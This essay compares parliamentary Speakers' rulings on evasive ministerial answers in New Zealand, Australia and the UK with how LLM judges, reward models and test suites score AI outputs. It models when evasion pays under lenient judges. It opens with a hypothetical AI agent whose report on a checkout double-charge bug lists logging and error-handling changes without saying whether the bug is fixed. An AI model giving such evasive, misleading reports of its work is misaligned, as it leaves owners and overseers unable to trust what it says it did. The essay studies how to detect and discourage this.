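# Lenient Judges and Evasive Answers: What Parliamentary Relevance Rulings Suggest for Scoring AI Outputs

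## Staying on topic and answering the question

An evasive answer stays on the topic of a question without giving the information requested. Suppose a member of parliament asks the health minister how many of the region's ambulances were out of service last Friday night. The minister replies that ambulance crews do extraordinary work, that the government has given the service record funding, and that the previous government closed two ambulance stations. The whole reply is about ambulances and may be true, but it doesn't include the number the member asked for.

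Or suppose a shop's checkout page is charging customers twice. The owner asks an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix the problem and confirm that the fix works. The agent reports that it has reviewed the payment code, improved the error handling and added more detailed logging. The owner cannot tell from this report whether customers will still be charged twice.

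Both replies go before a judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides if an output meets a standard. In parliament the judge is the Speaker, who presides over the chamber and rules on its procedure. For the agent it may be a person, another language model or a set of automatic tests. A judge that checks only whether the reply is on the subject will pass both. The replies are compliant, meaning they meet the standard as the judge applies it. They are not responsive, because they neither provide the requested information or finished task nor say plainly that it is unavailable. An output that is compliant but not responsive is an evasion, whether or not anyone intended it. Leniency is a judge's tendency to accept outputs that are not responsive or not correct.

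Parliaments have long ruled on replies like the minister's, sometimes strictly and sometimes loosely. Whether those rulings can help people who score AI outputs depends first on what each kind of judge can check.

### Question time and the Speaker

Parliaments on the British model set aside part of the sitting day for members to question ministers aloud. In the UK House of Commons, they do this for an hour a day, Monday to Thursday, and the questions must concern the responsibilities of the department whose turn it is (UK Parliament, *Question Time*). Each department answers once every five sitting weeks, and the Prime Minister answers every Wednesday at midday (Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, *Guide to Parliamentary Work*, 2024).

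According to the Parliament of Australia's *Rules governing questions*, the official purpose of questions in the House of Representatives is to obtain facts or press for action. The Commons Speaker said much the same in a statement in Hansard (2001), the official record of debates, and added that answers should keep to the points in the question. But members who want detailed information tend to ask in writing, which the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 1* suggests is one reason the spoken session leans towards politically significant issues. Ministers are sometimes right to interpret a question as an attack.

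The Speaker applies the standing orders, the chamber's written rules, often after a member raises a point of order, which is a formal complaint that someone is breaking one. The Parliament of Australia counts these on-the-spot rulings among the Speaker's most demanding tasks. It describes Speakers as "somewhat lenient" in applying the rules on questions, and says they also allow the Prime Minister some latitude in answering. The reason is that, as Speakers have remarked, few spoken questions are strictly in order, and rigid enforcement would undermine the whole session. A judge can therefore be lenient without being careless, because the session may depend on leniency.

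How far a Speaker may judge an answer varies by chamber. New Zealand's rule requires a reply to "address the question", and Australia's House of Representatives requires an answer to be "directly relevant". The Commons Speaker claims much less authority. In March 2021, after a member challenged the accuracy of something the Prime Minister had said, the Speaker told the House that the Chair "is not, and cannot be, responsible for the content of ministerial answers" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). Five years later, the MP Paul Holmes asked how members might get the standing orders reformed so that the Speaker could decide what is an answer and what is "a completely pathetic response". The Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, replied that "there is an assumption that the person knows the answer" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He was partly joking at the government's expense, but the difficulty is real, because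 a judge who demands an answer needs some way of telling a minister who won't say from one who doesn't know.

### Scoring AI outputs

Human raters can score AI outputs directly, either by marking a single output as acceptable or by picking the better of two. This is slow and expensive, so developers have built substitutes. One is the reward model, which learns to predict human ratings. In the standard recipe, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) summarises, raters choose between pairs of responses, the reward model learns from their choices to give any response a single number, and that number becomes the reward for training another model.

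An LLM judge needs no such training. A developer instructs a large language model to score or accept another system's output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of reporting the fraction of responses that the LLM judge marks "correct" as if it were the fraction that is correct. Many such judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that rubrics are of limited help if the judge has nothing to check the response against, and that existing LLM judges often just read the response. An LLM judge that reads only the agent's report on the checkout page is in much the same position as a Speaker, who hears the minister and never sees the ministry's files. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even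 with detailed criteria, the strongest models make many mistakes when they check the work of research and coding agents.

Test suites run the code and compare what it does with what it should do, so fluent prose doesn't affect the result. But they only catch errors that their tests cover. If nobody wrote a test for the double charge, the agent's logging improvements will pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes suites in actual use that accept too much incorrect code, although on average they still distinguish it from correct code.

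### Four things a judge might check

"Is this a good answer?" combines several questions, and a reply can do well on some and badly on others. A judge might check whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether it is accurate, and, if it is a refusal, whether the responder says so and justifies it.

Topic is the cheapest to check. The judge needs only the question and the reply side by side, and no knowledge of ambulances.

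Responsiveness is harder to judge than topic, because the judge has to decide what the question asked for and then look for it in the reply. This is easy when the question is "how many", but almost any reply on the subject counts as an answer to "what is the government doing about ambulances?", so being responsive means little more than staying on topic. A vague request to an AI agent, such as "improve the payment code", has the same problem. A judge can therefore sometimes seem lenient because the question was vague. When the question is specific, a chamber could in principle ask its Speaker to rule on more than whether the answer is on topic. A motion in the Victorian state parliament (Newbury, 2024, *Sessional Orders*) proposed that answers be "direct, factual, succinct and responsive", and that the Speaker be able to order a written reply by the next sitting day when a spoken one was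 not responsive.

Accuracy is a further, separate matter. "Eleven" is a responsive answer to the ambulance question even if the true figure is nineteen, and a judge can only discover the error by checking the records. The minister's evasive reply might pass a thorough fact-check, since every claim in it could be true, so more careful fact-checking would not catch this kind of evasion.

A plain statement that the answer is unavailable counts as responsive, provided that it is true. "I don't have the figure and will write to the member by Friday" gives no number, but nobody who hears it will think they got one. The same goes for an agent that reports, "I could not reproduce the double charge, so I have changed nothing." Australian ministers have no duty to answer, though the Parliament of Australia's *Answers* notes that outright refusals are relatively rare and mostly concern sensitive matters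 such as security or Cabinet discussions. If a minister states a refusal to answer a written question, "with or without reasons", that technically counts as a full answer. A promise to supply the information later does not count if the matter lies wholly within the minister's responsibility, and the question then stays on the Notice Paper, the chamber's published list. The clerks therefore record whether a minister has declared a refusal and leave others to judge the reasons.

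A judge of AI outputs has to go further. If a bare "this is not possible" always passes, giving that answer takes as little effort as any evasion and much less than doing the work. But a judge who never accepts a refusal pushes the responder towards bluffing, which is the problem Hoyle's remark points to.

### Two rates

A judge can make two kinds of error, rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones, so we need two numbers to describe its performance. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. The true negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. A lenient judge has a low true negative rate, while a judge that is too harsh on good work has a low true positive rate.

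Lee and colleagues give the extreme case: a judge that accepts everything. Its true positive rate is perfect and its true negative rate is zero, and it reports a score of 100% for every system it ever sees. Short of that extreme, the share of outputs that a judge accepts mixes good outputs that it passes rightly with bad ones that it passes by mistake. If θ is the true share of good outputs, then on average

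share accepted = θ × (true positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (1 − true negative rate).

Their illustrative judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7. A system that gets 20% of its answers right will score 0.18 + 0.24, or 42%, while one that gets 90% right will score 84%. The judge therefore more than doubles the weak system's score and slightly lowers the strong one's. Anyone who knows both rates can solve the formula for θ, the system's true accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, using a sample of human-labelled cases to estimate the rates.

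A single figure for agreement with humans doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, while the judge alone rejected 10.8% and alone accepted 0.9%. If the human verdicts are taken as the truth, the judge accepted 85% of the good answers (its true positive rate) and rejected about 97% of the bad ones (its true negative rate), so it was stricter than the human raters. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were factually consistent but underspecified, so part of the disagreement may be about whether a true but incomplete answer should pass.

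Other judges tend to be lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small models were wrong answers accepted as correct. This is a share of all errors, not the rate at which the models accept wrong answers, so it would rise if the test set contained more wrong answers, even if the judge stayed the same.

### When evasion pays

A small model, introduced here, connects these rates to the choice between answering and evading. A responder, either a minister or an AI system, receives a reward R each time the judge accepts an output. A real answer carries a burden c, which for an agent is the effort of doing the task and for a minister might be an embarrassing headline. An evasion carries no burden. The judge accepts real answers with probability p_a and evasions with probability p_e.

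Answering then earns R × p_a − c on average, and evading earns R × p_e. Evasion pays when the second amount is larger, which rearranges to

R(p_a − p_e) < c.

If all real answers are good ones, p_a is the true positive rate. The other probability is one minus the true negative rate *on evasions*. The overall true negative rate can make a judge look better at rejecting evasions than it is, because a judge that catches nearly every wrong answer may still accept evasions.

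With R = 10 and c = 3, three judges give these results:

| Judge | p_a | p_e | Answering earns | Evading earns | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Evasion |
| Discriminating | 0.95 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 | Answering |
| Harsh | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Evasion |

The harsh judge rejects four evasions in five, while the discriminating judge rejects only half. Evasion is still the better choice under the harsh judge, because that judge accepts real answers too rarely to justify the extra 3 they require. At these stakes, answering is better only if the acceptance rate for real answers (p_a) exceeds the rate for evasions (p_e) by more than 0.3. Lowering both of the lenient judge's acceptance rates by the same amount leaves the gap at 0.2, so evasion remains the better choice. Rejecting half of everything at random is worse, since it cuts the gap to 0.1.

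Under a lenient judge, where the gap is 0.2, answering also becomes worthwhile if the reward doubles to 20 or the cost of a real answer falls below 2. A chamber or developer that can't get a better judge might still be able to lower that cost by asking easier questions.

This inequality is familiar in the economics of crime. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) applies it to someone deciding whether to steal: a risk-neutral person obeys the law if the fine, multiplied by one minus the sum of the probabilities of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, exceeds the gain from the theft. Harsh mistakes therefore weaken the incentive to obey exactly as much as lenient ones. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this on 48 students in Milan, who could take €10 from an anonymous partner at the risk of a €10 fine. With no judicial errors, 29% stole. The figure was 81% when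 half of the thieves escaped punishment, 87% when half of the honest students were fined, and 77% when each error had a one in four chance. The sum of the two error probabilities was the same in all three conditions with errors, and the amount of theft was roughly the same too.

In a second experiment with 144 other students, wrongful fines led to more theft than wrongful acquittals did, with 92% stealing against 75%. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to expected utility, since it disappeared once they adjusted the starting sums to equalise what a theft was worth to the subject. This fairly directly supports the claim about harshness, at least for people who know the odds and have money at stake.

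Lando and Mungan (2018) dispute the symmetry, arguing that wrongful convictions can sometimes increase deterrence, or frighten people away from harmless acts. Earlier literature gives mistaken identity as one reason for doubt. A person may go to prison for somebody else's crime whether or not they commit one of their own, so the risk gives them no reason to offend. That objection is weaker when the judge examines the output itself and knows who produced it. The worry about harmless acts still applies, because a harsh judge may discourage responders from attempting hard questions.

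### What the model leaves out

The model has one round, but real questioning often has more. UK Parliament's *Supplementary questions* explains that a member can usually follow a minister's prepared answer with further questions on the same topic, without notice. If the lenient judge ruled twice, independently, and an evader had to get past both rulings, the chance of evading successfully would fall from 0.75 to about 0.56. Answering would then be the better strategy, provided a real answer still settled the matter at once. But the two rulings are probably not independent, because a Speaker who thinks staying on the subject is enough will presumably think so the second time too.

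The model also leaves out reputation and audience, and ministers have both. A Speaker who takes no responsibility for the content of answers treats real answers and evasions alike, so the gap is zero and the model predicts that no minister in the Commons would ever give an answer that hurts them. Some ministers do, so they must be moved by something else, such as voters, journalists, colleagues, or a sense of duty. An AI agent's report on a routine task may have no audience except the judge, in which case the judge's errors would matter more than a Speaker's do.

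Parliament is only an analogy, and it needs testing. Ministers evade on purpose. The Conservative MP Sir Edward Leigh told the Commons in March 2026 that "Prime Ministers have always tried to dodge questions" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). An AI system may have no such aim and may evade only because its training kept rewarding evasive outputs. The arithmetic may also differ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with an unreliable judge, and there too the decisive number is the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, which statisticians call Youden's index. But good outputs carry no extra penalty in that model, so any gap above zero eventually eliminates the bad ones, as long as the system sometimes produces a good one. A gap of 0.2, which leaves the minister better off evading, would in that model still teach the system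 to answer, though more slowly.

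## One rule under successive Speakers in New Zealand

New Zealand's standing order on ministers' replies mainly requires a minister to give an answer "that seeks to address the question asked" if it "can be given consistently with the public interest". This requirement was in Standing Order 383 when Lockwood Smith explained in *The Speakership* (2011) how he applied it as Speaker, and it is now the first sentence of Standing Order 396. Seven Speakers have applied it since 2001. Smith took it to require a real answer to any clear question, while others accepted almost anything on the right subject.

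### "Address" and "answer"

In 2001 Speaker Jonathan Hunt ruled that a minister's reply had to address the question, but that "an adequate answer might not result" and the Speaker could not judge whether the reply was adequate. In 2005 his successor, Margaret Wilson, ruled that an answer had to be relevant to the subject of the question. She called "answer" a neutral word and said "the test of adequacy" lay in the word "address".

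The two rulings are similar, but Wilson's is more generous to ministers. The minister who praises the ambulance crews but never gives the number is in order under Hunt's ruling, though the answer may or may not be adequate, whereas under Wilson's ruling it counts as adequate.

The NZ Herald reported in early 2009 that, in practice, any reference to the subject was enough, "however vague or tangential". Wilson was not always happy with the results and sometimes told ministers to give fuller replies. When MPs from the centre-right National Party, then in opposition, complained, she hinted that changing the rule was the House's job, not hers. In a 2007 law review article, which Smith quotes, she wrote that ministers had become skilled at turning questions into attacks on the opposition.

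Even then, ministers could not give any reply they liked. RNZ's *Question Time answers become optional* (2023) recounts that Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, asked Hunt in 2003 whether a minister could simply say "rhubarb". Hunt said no, because questions deserved an answer, and added that the disputed question had received one. The Prime Minister, Helen Clark, had not given the questioner what he wanted, but her reply contained new information. Gerry Brownlee, a National MP, asked Wilson the rhubarb question in 2007, and she made the minister address what he had asked.

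### Smith's reading of the rule

National won the 2008 election, and Smith, one of its MPs, became Speaker. On the first sitting day of 2009, Labour MP Trevor Mallard asked the Minister of Labour, Kate Wilkinson, how much that week's rise in the minimum wage would add, in real terms, to a full-time worker's weekly income. Smith was displeased with her reply and told her to answer again. The NZ Herald called this almost unheard of and described the jaws of her National colleagues "collectively dropping in shock".

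Smith reasoned that the question was perfectly clear and that Wilkinson's officials had had plenty of time to produce a factual answer. RNZ's *Parliament's Speaker has outlined his approach to Question Time* (2023) explains that New Zealand ministers see the primary question, the first in each group, beforehand. This notice avoids much of the difficulty Sir Lindsay Hoyle raised at Westminster, of distinguishing a minister who won't answer from one who doesn't know. Smith didn't need to know the figure himself, only that the department could work it out and that the reply did not contain it.

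Smith put the approach into a ruling the same year: "Where a question is clear I expect Ministers to answer it". He would accept a minister's decision that an answer would not be in the public interest.

By his own account, Smith won a bottle of wine with this reading before he ever ruled on it. A senior colleague said over dinner that ministers only had to address questions. Smith said they had to answer them, and the colleague bet against him and then looked up the standing order. Smith explains his reasoning in his article. The order says that ministers must give an answer, and he does not think "answer" is a neutral word, since an answer relates directly to a question. He also argues that the drafters would not have made an exception for the public interest unless they expected ministers to answer. He takes the phrase "seeks to address the question" as a recognition that some questions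 have no answer, in which case a minister must at least speak to the question's subject.

The point about the exception is the strongest part of this argument. If a minister only had to mention the subject, as Wilson read the rule, they could nearly always find something harmless to say, and the House would hardly need a public-interest exception. The point about "answer" is weaker, because people often use the word for any reply. The order also applies "seeks to address" to every question, with no sign that the drafters had only unanswerable ones in mind. A defender of Wilson could say that "seeks to" requires only an attempt.

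RNZ's *Speaker nods towards large changes to Parliament's Question Time* (2025) suggests another possible explanation of the phrase, which is that the drafters presumably wanted to stop ministers from answering questions about economics with remarks about cricket or the weather. If so, relevance was required in addition to an answer, and later Speakers accepted it in place of one. This would support Smith's reading, but it is a guess, and neither he nor RNZ cites any record of the drafters' intent. Besides the wording, Smith considered which reading would best help the House hold the government to account.

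Smith applied the strict reading, which required ministers to answer the question, only to clear, concise requests for information. He recognised two other kinds of question: thinly disguised political statements and requests for an opinion. A member who made a political statement could expect one in return, as long as the minister addressed the same subject. A request for an opinion had no particular answer, so again the minister had only to stay on the subject. Smith conceded that some of the political statements broke the rules on asking questions, but he allowed them because stopping them would have disrupted the session too much.

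This makes the strict rule usable and gives members a reason to ask short factual questions. It also means that much depends on how the Speaker sorts the questions. A second NZ Herald report from Smith's early months includes some awkward cases. Phil Goff, the Labour leader, asked the Prime Minister, John Key, about the current status of a skills strategy that Labour had developed in government. This was on its face a request for information, but according to the Herald, Goff was trying to make Key look uninformed, and Key's thin replies suggested that he did not know the document well. Goff also asked whether talk of a nine-day working fortnight meant a 10% wage cut or some compensation for workers. If the government had not yet decided, the only responsive answer was to say so.

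### Whether answers improved under Smith

Smith reported in 2011 that answers were "by and large" much more informative. Government departments were putting more work into preparing ministers, and there had been "glaring embarrassments" when they did not. Members were beginning to see the benefit of shorter questions, though he called that "still work in progress". He sensed that the public approved. Question time, which used to run for an hour and 40 minutes, now typically took an hour.

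The change in length, the only figure in the list, is poor evidence about answers because Smith attributes it to two other reforms. Members had been raising points of order to interrupt each other and score political points, and once the Speaker heard one, others wanted to speak to it. Smith began to sit members down unless they quickly identified a breach of the rules. He also restricted tabling, the formal presentation of documents to the House. Members had been asking permission to table politically explosive documents, some of which did not exist. Smith required them to produce the document the same day, and refused to put requests to the House for material already available to everyone, such as recent press reports.

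Both reforms would shorten the session regardless of what ministers said, while making ministers answer twice would, if anything, lengthen it. Sessions were also short under Adrian Rurawhe, a much more permissive Speaker. RNZ's *The unbridled Question Time* (2023) describes them as shorter, louder and more chaotic than they had been for a while. The reforms may also have affected people's impressions of the answers, since a better-humoured House probably seems better run.

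The only evidence about the answers themselves is testimony, though it comes from both main parties. Judith Collins, who had been a National minister when Smith was Speaker, said in 2018 that he was "very tough on us as ministers" and made them answer questions as well as address them. Newshub, which reported her remarks, also quoted Chris Hipkins, a Labour MP who had been in opposition in those years, as saying that Smith was willing to give the opposition "a little more scope" when ministers were clearly evasive or had not mastered the detail. Collins's praise carries some weight because she was one of the ministers Smith was tough on. But National was in opposition by 2018, and she was using Smith's example to criticise the Speaker of the day.

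Journalists mostly admired Smith. The NZ Herald's first column came out within days of the Wilkinson ruling, too early to judge results. RNZ wrote in 2025 that Smith had improved question time "markedly", but gave no evidence. In a piece on his successor, the Herald credited Smith with rescuing question time by making ministers *address* the question, a standard Smith himself thought too low. The writer may have used the word loosely, but it leaves some doubt about how far practice had moved.

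Labour had the most to gain from Smith's ruling, but its MPs thought he applied it inconsistently, and they reminded him constantly when ministers strayed from the question. The NZ Herald later wrote that Labour had pushed the boundaries by objecting to just about any reply. A party that benefits from every successful complaint has reason to make a lot of them, so the number of complaints is a bad guide to how often Smith got it wrong. It does suggest that a Speaker who is willing to rule on answers will have to deal with many more requests to do so.

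Nobody seems to have counted answers before and after Smith became Speaker. The official record would make a count possible, but neither Smith nor the people who praised him give one. Researchers have measured New Zealand's share of unanswered questions, but they did so to compare parliaments, not to track one chamber through a change of Speaker.

Even a before-and-after count would need care, because the government changed along with the Speaker in 2008. New ministers have less of a record to defend and may find it easier to be frank. The handover from Smith to David Carter in 2013 would be a cleaner comparison, since National was in power before and after. The count would also have to separate out friendly questions from the government's own MPs. New Zealand Parliament's *Thursday, 3 September 2026* (2026), the official record of that day's sitting, includes a typical one. Dan Bidois, a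 National MP, asked a National minister whether the government was considering a capital gains tax on properties used as both home and business. The minister immediately said no, and presumably would have under any Speaker.

Ministers probably gave straighter answers to clear questions under Smith. Politicians from both main parties later praised how he dealt with evasive ministers, though Labour MPs at the time complained about the quality of the answers and his consistency. This evidence doesn't show how much straighter the answers were.

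### Carter, Mallard and Rurawhe

Whatever Smith achieved depended on him personally. The rule did not change when he left in 2013 to become High Commissioner in London. According to the NZ Herald, his successor, Carter, also a National MP, made it clear that he would pursue ministerial accountability in his own way, not Smith's.

Mallard, the Labour MP who had asked the original minimum-wage question, succeeded Carter as Speaker, and accounts of how strict he was conflict. In 2018 Collins accused him of returning to the practice under Hunt and Wilson, when ministers only had to address the question. But RNZ ranks him as the strictest recent Speaker after Smith.

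Both may be right, because a Speaker can be strict about how members behave and still let ministers give evasive spoken answers. Mallard ruled questions out of order as soon as they strayed outside the rules. He took supplementary questions away from parties whose MPs interjected and gave them to their opponents, which led National's deputy leader, Paula Bennett, to walk out of what she called a "weird, warped quiz show". He was also unusually strict about ministers' written answers, which helped the opposition, but Collins was complaining about spoken ones.

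Rurawhe, also from Labour, took over from Mallard and interfered as little as he could. He said most parties wanted a more robust question time, so he let members ask questions that were out of order and left ministers to deal with them. If a minister replied that she had no responsibility for the matter, he said, "then that's the answer", and members of the public would "make their own judgments". According to RNZ, question time increasingly became a contest of political statements, with much less information. By June 2023 Rurawhe had tightened his approach slightly by requiring at least one part of every question to be in order.

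A Speaker who is lenient about questions tends to be lenient about answers too. Under Smith's own classification, a member who makes an accusation can demand little more than a remark on the same subject. The opposition still seemed pleased with its new freedom. RNZ thought the opposition was giving up its most effective tactic, a tight line of questions within the rules, for accusations that a minister could simply deny.

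### Brownlee and "the question is addressed"

Brownlee became Speaker after National returned to government in 2023. On 12 December Grant Robertson of Labour complained that a minister had not said whether she was ruling something out. Brownlee replied, "The question is asked; an answer is given; the question is addressed." Hipkins then asked whether a minister could now get away with saying "rhubarb", and reminded the House that Brownlee had once put the same point to a Speaker. Brownlee said he had received a very unsatisfactory answer at the time and was sorry he could not give a better one.

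Brownlee went further that afternoon. Rawiri Waititi, a co-leader of Te Pāti Māori, had asked Peters, by then a minister, a question in Māori. Peters seems to have missed the interpreter's translation, and when Waititi would not repeat the question in English, Peters refused to answer it. Brownlee held that ministers decide whether they can give an answer. Marama Davidson of the Green Party then cited Smith's 2009 ruling that ministers should answer clear questions. According to RNZ, Brownlee said that the ruling stood but that it was "not for the Speaker to determine the interpretation". This was odd, since interpreting the rules is a large part of a Speaker's job. Labour's Kieran McAnulty asked him to think about it and come back to the House.

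Brownlee gave a fuller statement a week later, which RNZ published with notes, and it was much stricter. He started from Smith's ruling that ministers should answer unless they consider it against the public interest, and added that they should use that exception sparingly. Ministers must make "a reasonable attempt to provide an informative answer", particularly to primary questions, because they have had time to prepare. But the House and the public were to judge the quality and accuracy of an answer. Dissatisfied members should probe with supplementary questions, and the Speaker would step in only when an answer was "manifestly inadequate", usually by allowing more supplementary questions.

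So "rhubarb" would presumably fail after all. The reply about hard-working ambulance crews might not, because although it is hardly a reasonable attempt to inform anyone, a Speaker could easily decide that it was not manifestly inadequate. In July 2025 Brownlee told the House that a minister had addressed a question, and that whether he had done so satisfactorily "is not for me to judge". Hunt had said almost the same thing in 2001.

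An exchange in September 2026 illustrates what ministers could do under this standard. Mike Davidson, a Green MP, asked the Minister of Local Government, Simon Watts, whether he had received any advice that a planned cap on rates (the property taxes that councils charge) would save some households nothing. Watts replied without saying yes or no. According to the New Zealand Parliament's record, he said savings would vary and would be "modest" where a council was already close to the cap, then described an average Hamilton household that would save about $15,800 over ten years.

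Davidson then quoted official feedback that higher charges for swimming pools, libraries and parking might cancel out the savings, and asked how Watts reconciled this with his claims. Watts said that his side of the House did not have "a credit card without a limit". The Speaker let both replies pass. Davidson's last question was whether the biggest savings would go to the owners of multimillion-dollar houses. The Speaker remarked that a concise answer would be good, and Watts said "No."

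Smith would have had good reason to press for a yes or no to the opening question, which was clear and which Watts had seen in advance. The question about reconciling the two claims is closer to a request for an opinion, so even Smith might have accepted the credit card answer.

### Leaving it to the voters

Brownlee's restraint follows an old precedent. In 1979 Speaker Richard Harrison ruled that the Speaker cannot force a minister to answer and is not responsible for the quality of the answer. RNZ points out that this ruling is older than the current rules on question time, but Speakers still quote it often. Speakers also cannot force an answer in practice. They can tell a minister to try again, but if the minister repeats the same reply, they can do little more than show displeasure and hope the public notices.

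Michael Cullen, a Labour MP and former Leader of the House, had a different worry about Smith's experiment. He said that once the Speaker starts to decide whether a minister has answered, the Speaker has to judge the detail of what the minister did or didn't say. The NZ Herald found this remarkable because Cullen's own party stood to gain from strictness, which also makes his doubt more credible.

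The rates debate has an example of what he feared. Davidson asked Watts whether including water investment had inflated his figures for one district's savings by nearly 80 percent. Watts said no and explained that he had been comparing average bills. A Speaker would have had to work through the disputed figures during question time to decide whether this explanation answered the question.

The public-interest exception also limits what a Speaker can do. Another ruling leaves the weighing of privacy, commercial sensitivity or national security to the minister, and a Speaker who has not seen the papers has no basis for overruling the minister's judgment.

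Brownlee said in his statement that "members and the voting public" should judge a refusal to answer, and Rurawhe had said much the same about questions. This principle is democratically sound, since ministers answer to the House and to voters, and a Speaker usually belongs to one of the parties in the dispute. But the argument works much better for refusals than for evasions. Anyone can recognise "I will not tell the House" as a refusal, but to recognise an evasion, a voter has to remember the question throughout a fluent reply and notice what is missing.

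Smith's approach would still leave the decision to voters, as Brownlee wanted, but would give them more evidence because more refusals would be made openly. A minister who is clearly asked for information must either supply it or say publicly that doing so would be against the public interest. The Speaker does not assess that claim and does not need to know the right answer.

Neither Smith nor Brownlee could compel a minister to answer, so that limit explains little of the difference between the two Speakers. Smith could make Wilkinson stand up again in front of her colleagues. Brownlee's remedy of extra supplementary questions works in a similar way, and Hipkins's recollection suggests that Smith used something like it too. Both remedies reduce what a minister gains by evading. The Speakers differed mainly in how bad a reply had to be before they acted.

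### The review of question time and the next Speaker

In July 2025 Brownlee raised the possibility of rewriting the rules for question time, whose format dates from 1984. McAnulty had asked whether members could now include commentary in their questions, after Peters asked a friendly question that contained a statement. Brownlee replied that question time was "largely an unequal competition", because members had to keep their questions concise and ministers did not always answer concisely. He wanted the Standing Orders Committee, which proposes changes to the House's rules, to consider letting members speak for a while before asking their question, as members do at Westminster.

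This would make the contest more even by loosening the rules for questions, but would leave the standard for answers unchanged. It might even make evasion easier, since a question that contains commentary is less likely to be a clear request for information. RNZ was also doubtful, and suggested that both sides might simply fight unfairly.

RNZ offered the ministerial statement as a local alternative to question time. After the statement, an MP from each of the other parties can make a speech, ask questions or both. These sessions have far fewer rules, yet RNZ thinks they tend to get more useful information out of ministers. It isn't sure why, and wonders whether the topics are less political or the ministers better prepared. Ministers usually choose when to make these statements, so they may also be choosing subjects on which they have little to hide.

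The committee was still hearing submissions on its three-yearly review that November, according to RNZ's *A former PM weighs in on Parliament's rules* (2025). It had invited views on topics including the scrutiny of government finances and legislation, as the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission* notes. It is unclear whether the committee ever recommended a change to question time. On 3 September 2026, with two sitting weeks left before the election, members were still asking short primary questions followed by supplementaries. None of the twelve committee reports presented that day came from the Standing Orders Committee.

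New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026 and does not yet have a new Speaker. News Wire's *Gerry Brownlee warns New Zealand parties not to rush a coalition deal* (2026) reports that Brownlee is leaving Parliament after 30 years. National has since sought recounts in two electorates, which has delayed the political timetable, according to interest.co.nz's *The new dates to watch for* (2026). The new Parliament must meet by 14 January 2027, and its members will then elect the Speaker who will interpret the rule.

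## Australia's change from "relevant" to "directly relevant" answers

Australia's House of Representatives changed the wording of its rule, unlike New Zealand, where different Speakers applied different standards under the same wording. Answers only had to be "relevant to the question" until 2010, when the House required them to be "directly relevant". The requirement is now in standing order 104, which also limits each answer to three minutes. Ministers can still decline to answer, so the order governs only what they say if they reply.

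### The 1993 forecast

The House's Procedure Committee, which reviews the chamber's rules, had twice proposed tightening the old requirement, but the House acted on neither proposal. In 1986 the committee recommended that answers should not introduce anything extraneous to the question. The government's draft response rejected this on the grounds that a complete answer might need material that only seemed extraneous. In 1992 the committee suggested that answers be concise, keep to the subject matter of the question and not debate it.

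A year later, the House Standing Committee on Procedure no longer expected rewording the rule to help much. *About time* (1993) predicted that relevance would remain a matter of opinion however tight the rule became, that Speakers would still find it hard to apply, and that points of order about it would still disrupt the session. Better answers would depend more on changes in attitude, among both the members asking questions and the ministers answering them, than on the wording of the rule.

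The committee preferred to criticize the length of answers, which it called "a matter of unarguable fact". The average question and answer took 2.5 minutes in 1976 and 5.8 minutes in 1992. Questions per session fell from 19.3 to 10.8 over the same period, even though sessions grew by about 14 minutes. The committee blamed ministers for talking longer.

Time limits on answers are attractive because a Speaker can enforce them with a clock. They leave room for more questions, but they don't make ministers answer those questions. A short reply, such as "our ambulance crews do extraordinary work", can be as evasive as a long one.

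### What the new word added

The House tightened the wording anyway, 17 years after the committee's forecast. The Parliament of Australia's guide to House practice says the change gave the Speaker "greater authority in what has long been a difficult area". Speakers can now require narrower answers and have more scope to tell a minister to return to the question. They already had some of this power, since under the old wording they sometimes ordered ministers to finish or sit down. The guide gives no figures for how often they used it before or after 2010.

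The Clerk of the House, its most senior official, gives the same account but adds that the "vast majority" of points of order in question time are still about relevance. The Parliament of South Australia's *Speaker's Statement* of July 2022 quotes this remark. The remark fits the 1993 forecast but is weak evidence that answers stayed the same. It describes the share of points of order that are about relevance, and the total number may have fallen. A stricter rule also gives members more to complain about, so complaints could continue even if answers improved.

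The Senate, Australia's upper house, had a temporary rule that also required answers to be "directly relevant", and by November 2010 senators were arguing about what that meant. The President of the Senate said that as long as an answer directly addressed the subject matter of the question, the chair could not require a particular answer. Senator Mitch Fifield, who managed the opposition's business, objected that the rule contained no subject-matter test. He said an answer had to be directly relevant to the question itself, and that being "in the ballpark" was not enough.

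Fifield's party stood to gain from a strict reading, but he was right about the text. He also accepted that the President could not tell a minister how to answer. This was consistent with his argument, because a chair can insist on an answer without choosing it, as Lockwood Smith did in New Zealand. The President missed that possibility and, unable to require a particular answer, accepted anything on the subject.

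### One question under the rulings

Speakers in the House of Representatives did the same. The effect is easiest to see with a two-part version of the member's ambulance question: "Were more than ten of the region's ambulances out of service last Friday night, and when did the minister find out?" Under a strict reading, the minister would have to address both parts or openly decline to answer one.

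Under the House's broadest ruling, an answer is directly relevant as long as the minister is addressing the policy topic of the question. The topic here is presumably the ambulance service, so "we have given the service record funding" is in order. It is hard to think of a reply that would be relevant but not directly relevant under this ruling. A minister who talked about income tax would be off the subject under either wording.

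Members also cannot demand a yes or no, even to a yes-or-no question. Ministers should be free to explain when a bare "yes" would be misleading, as it would if twelve ambulances were off the road but eight of those were having a routine service. But the same ruling also allows the answer "the number varies from night to night", which doesn't explain anything.

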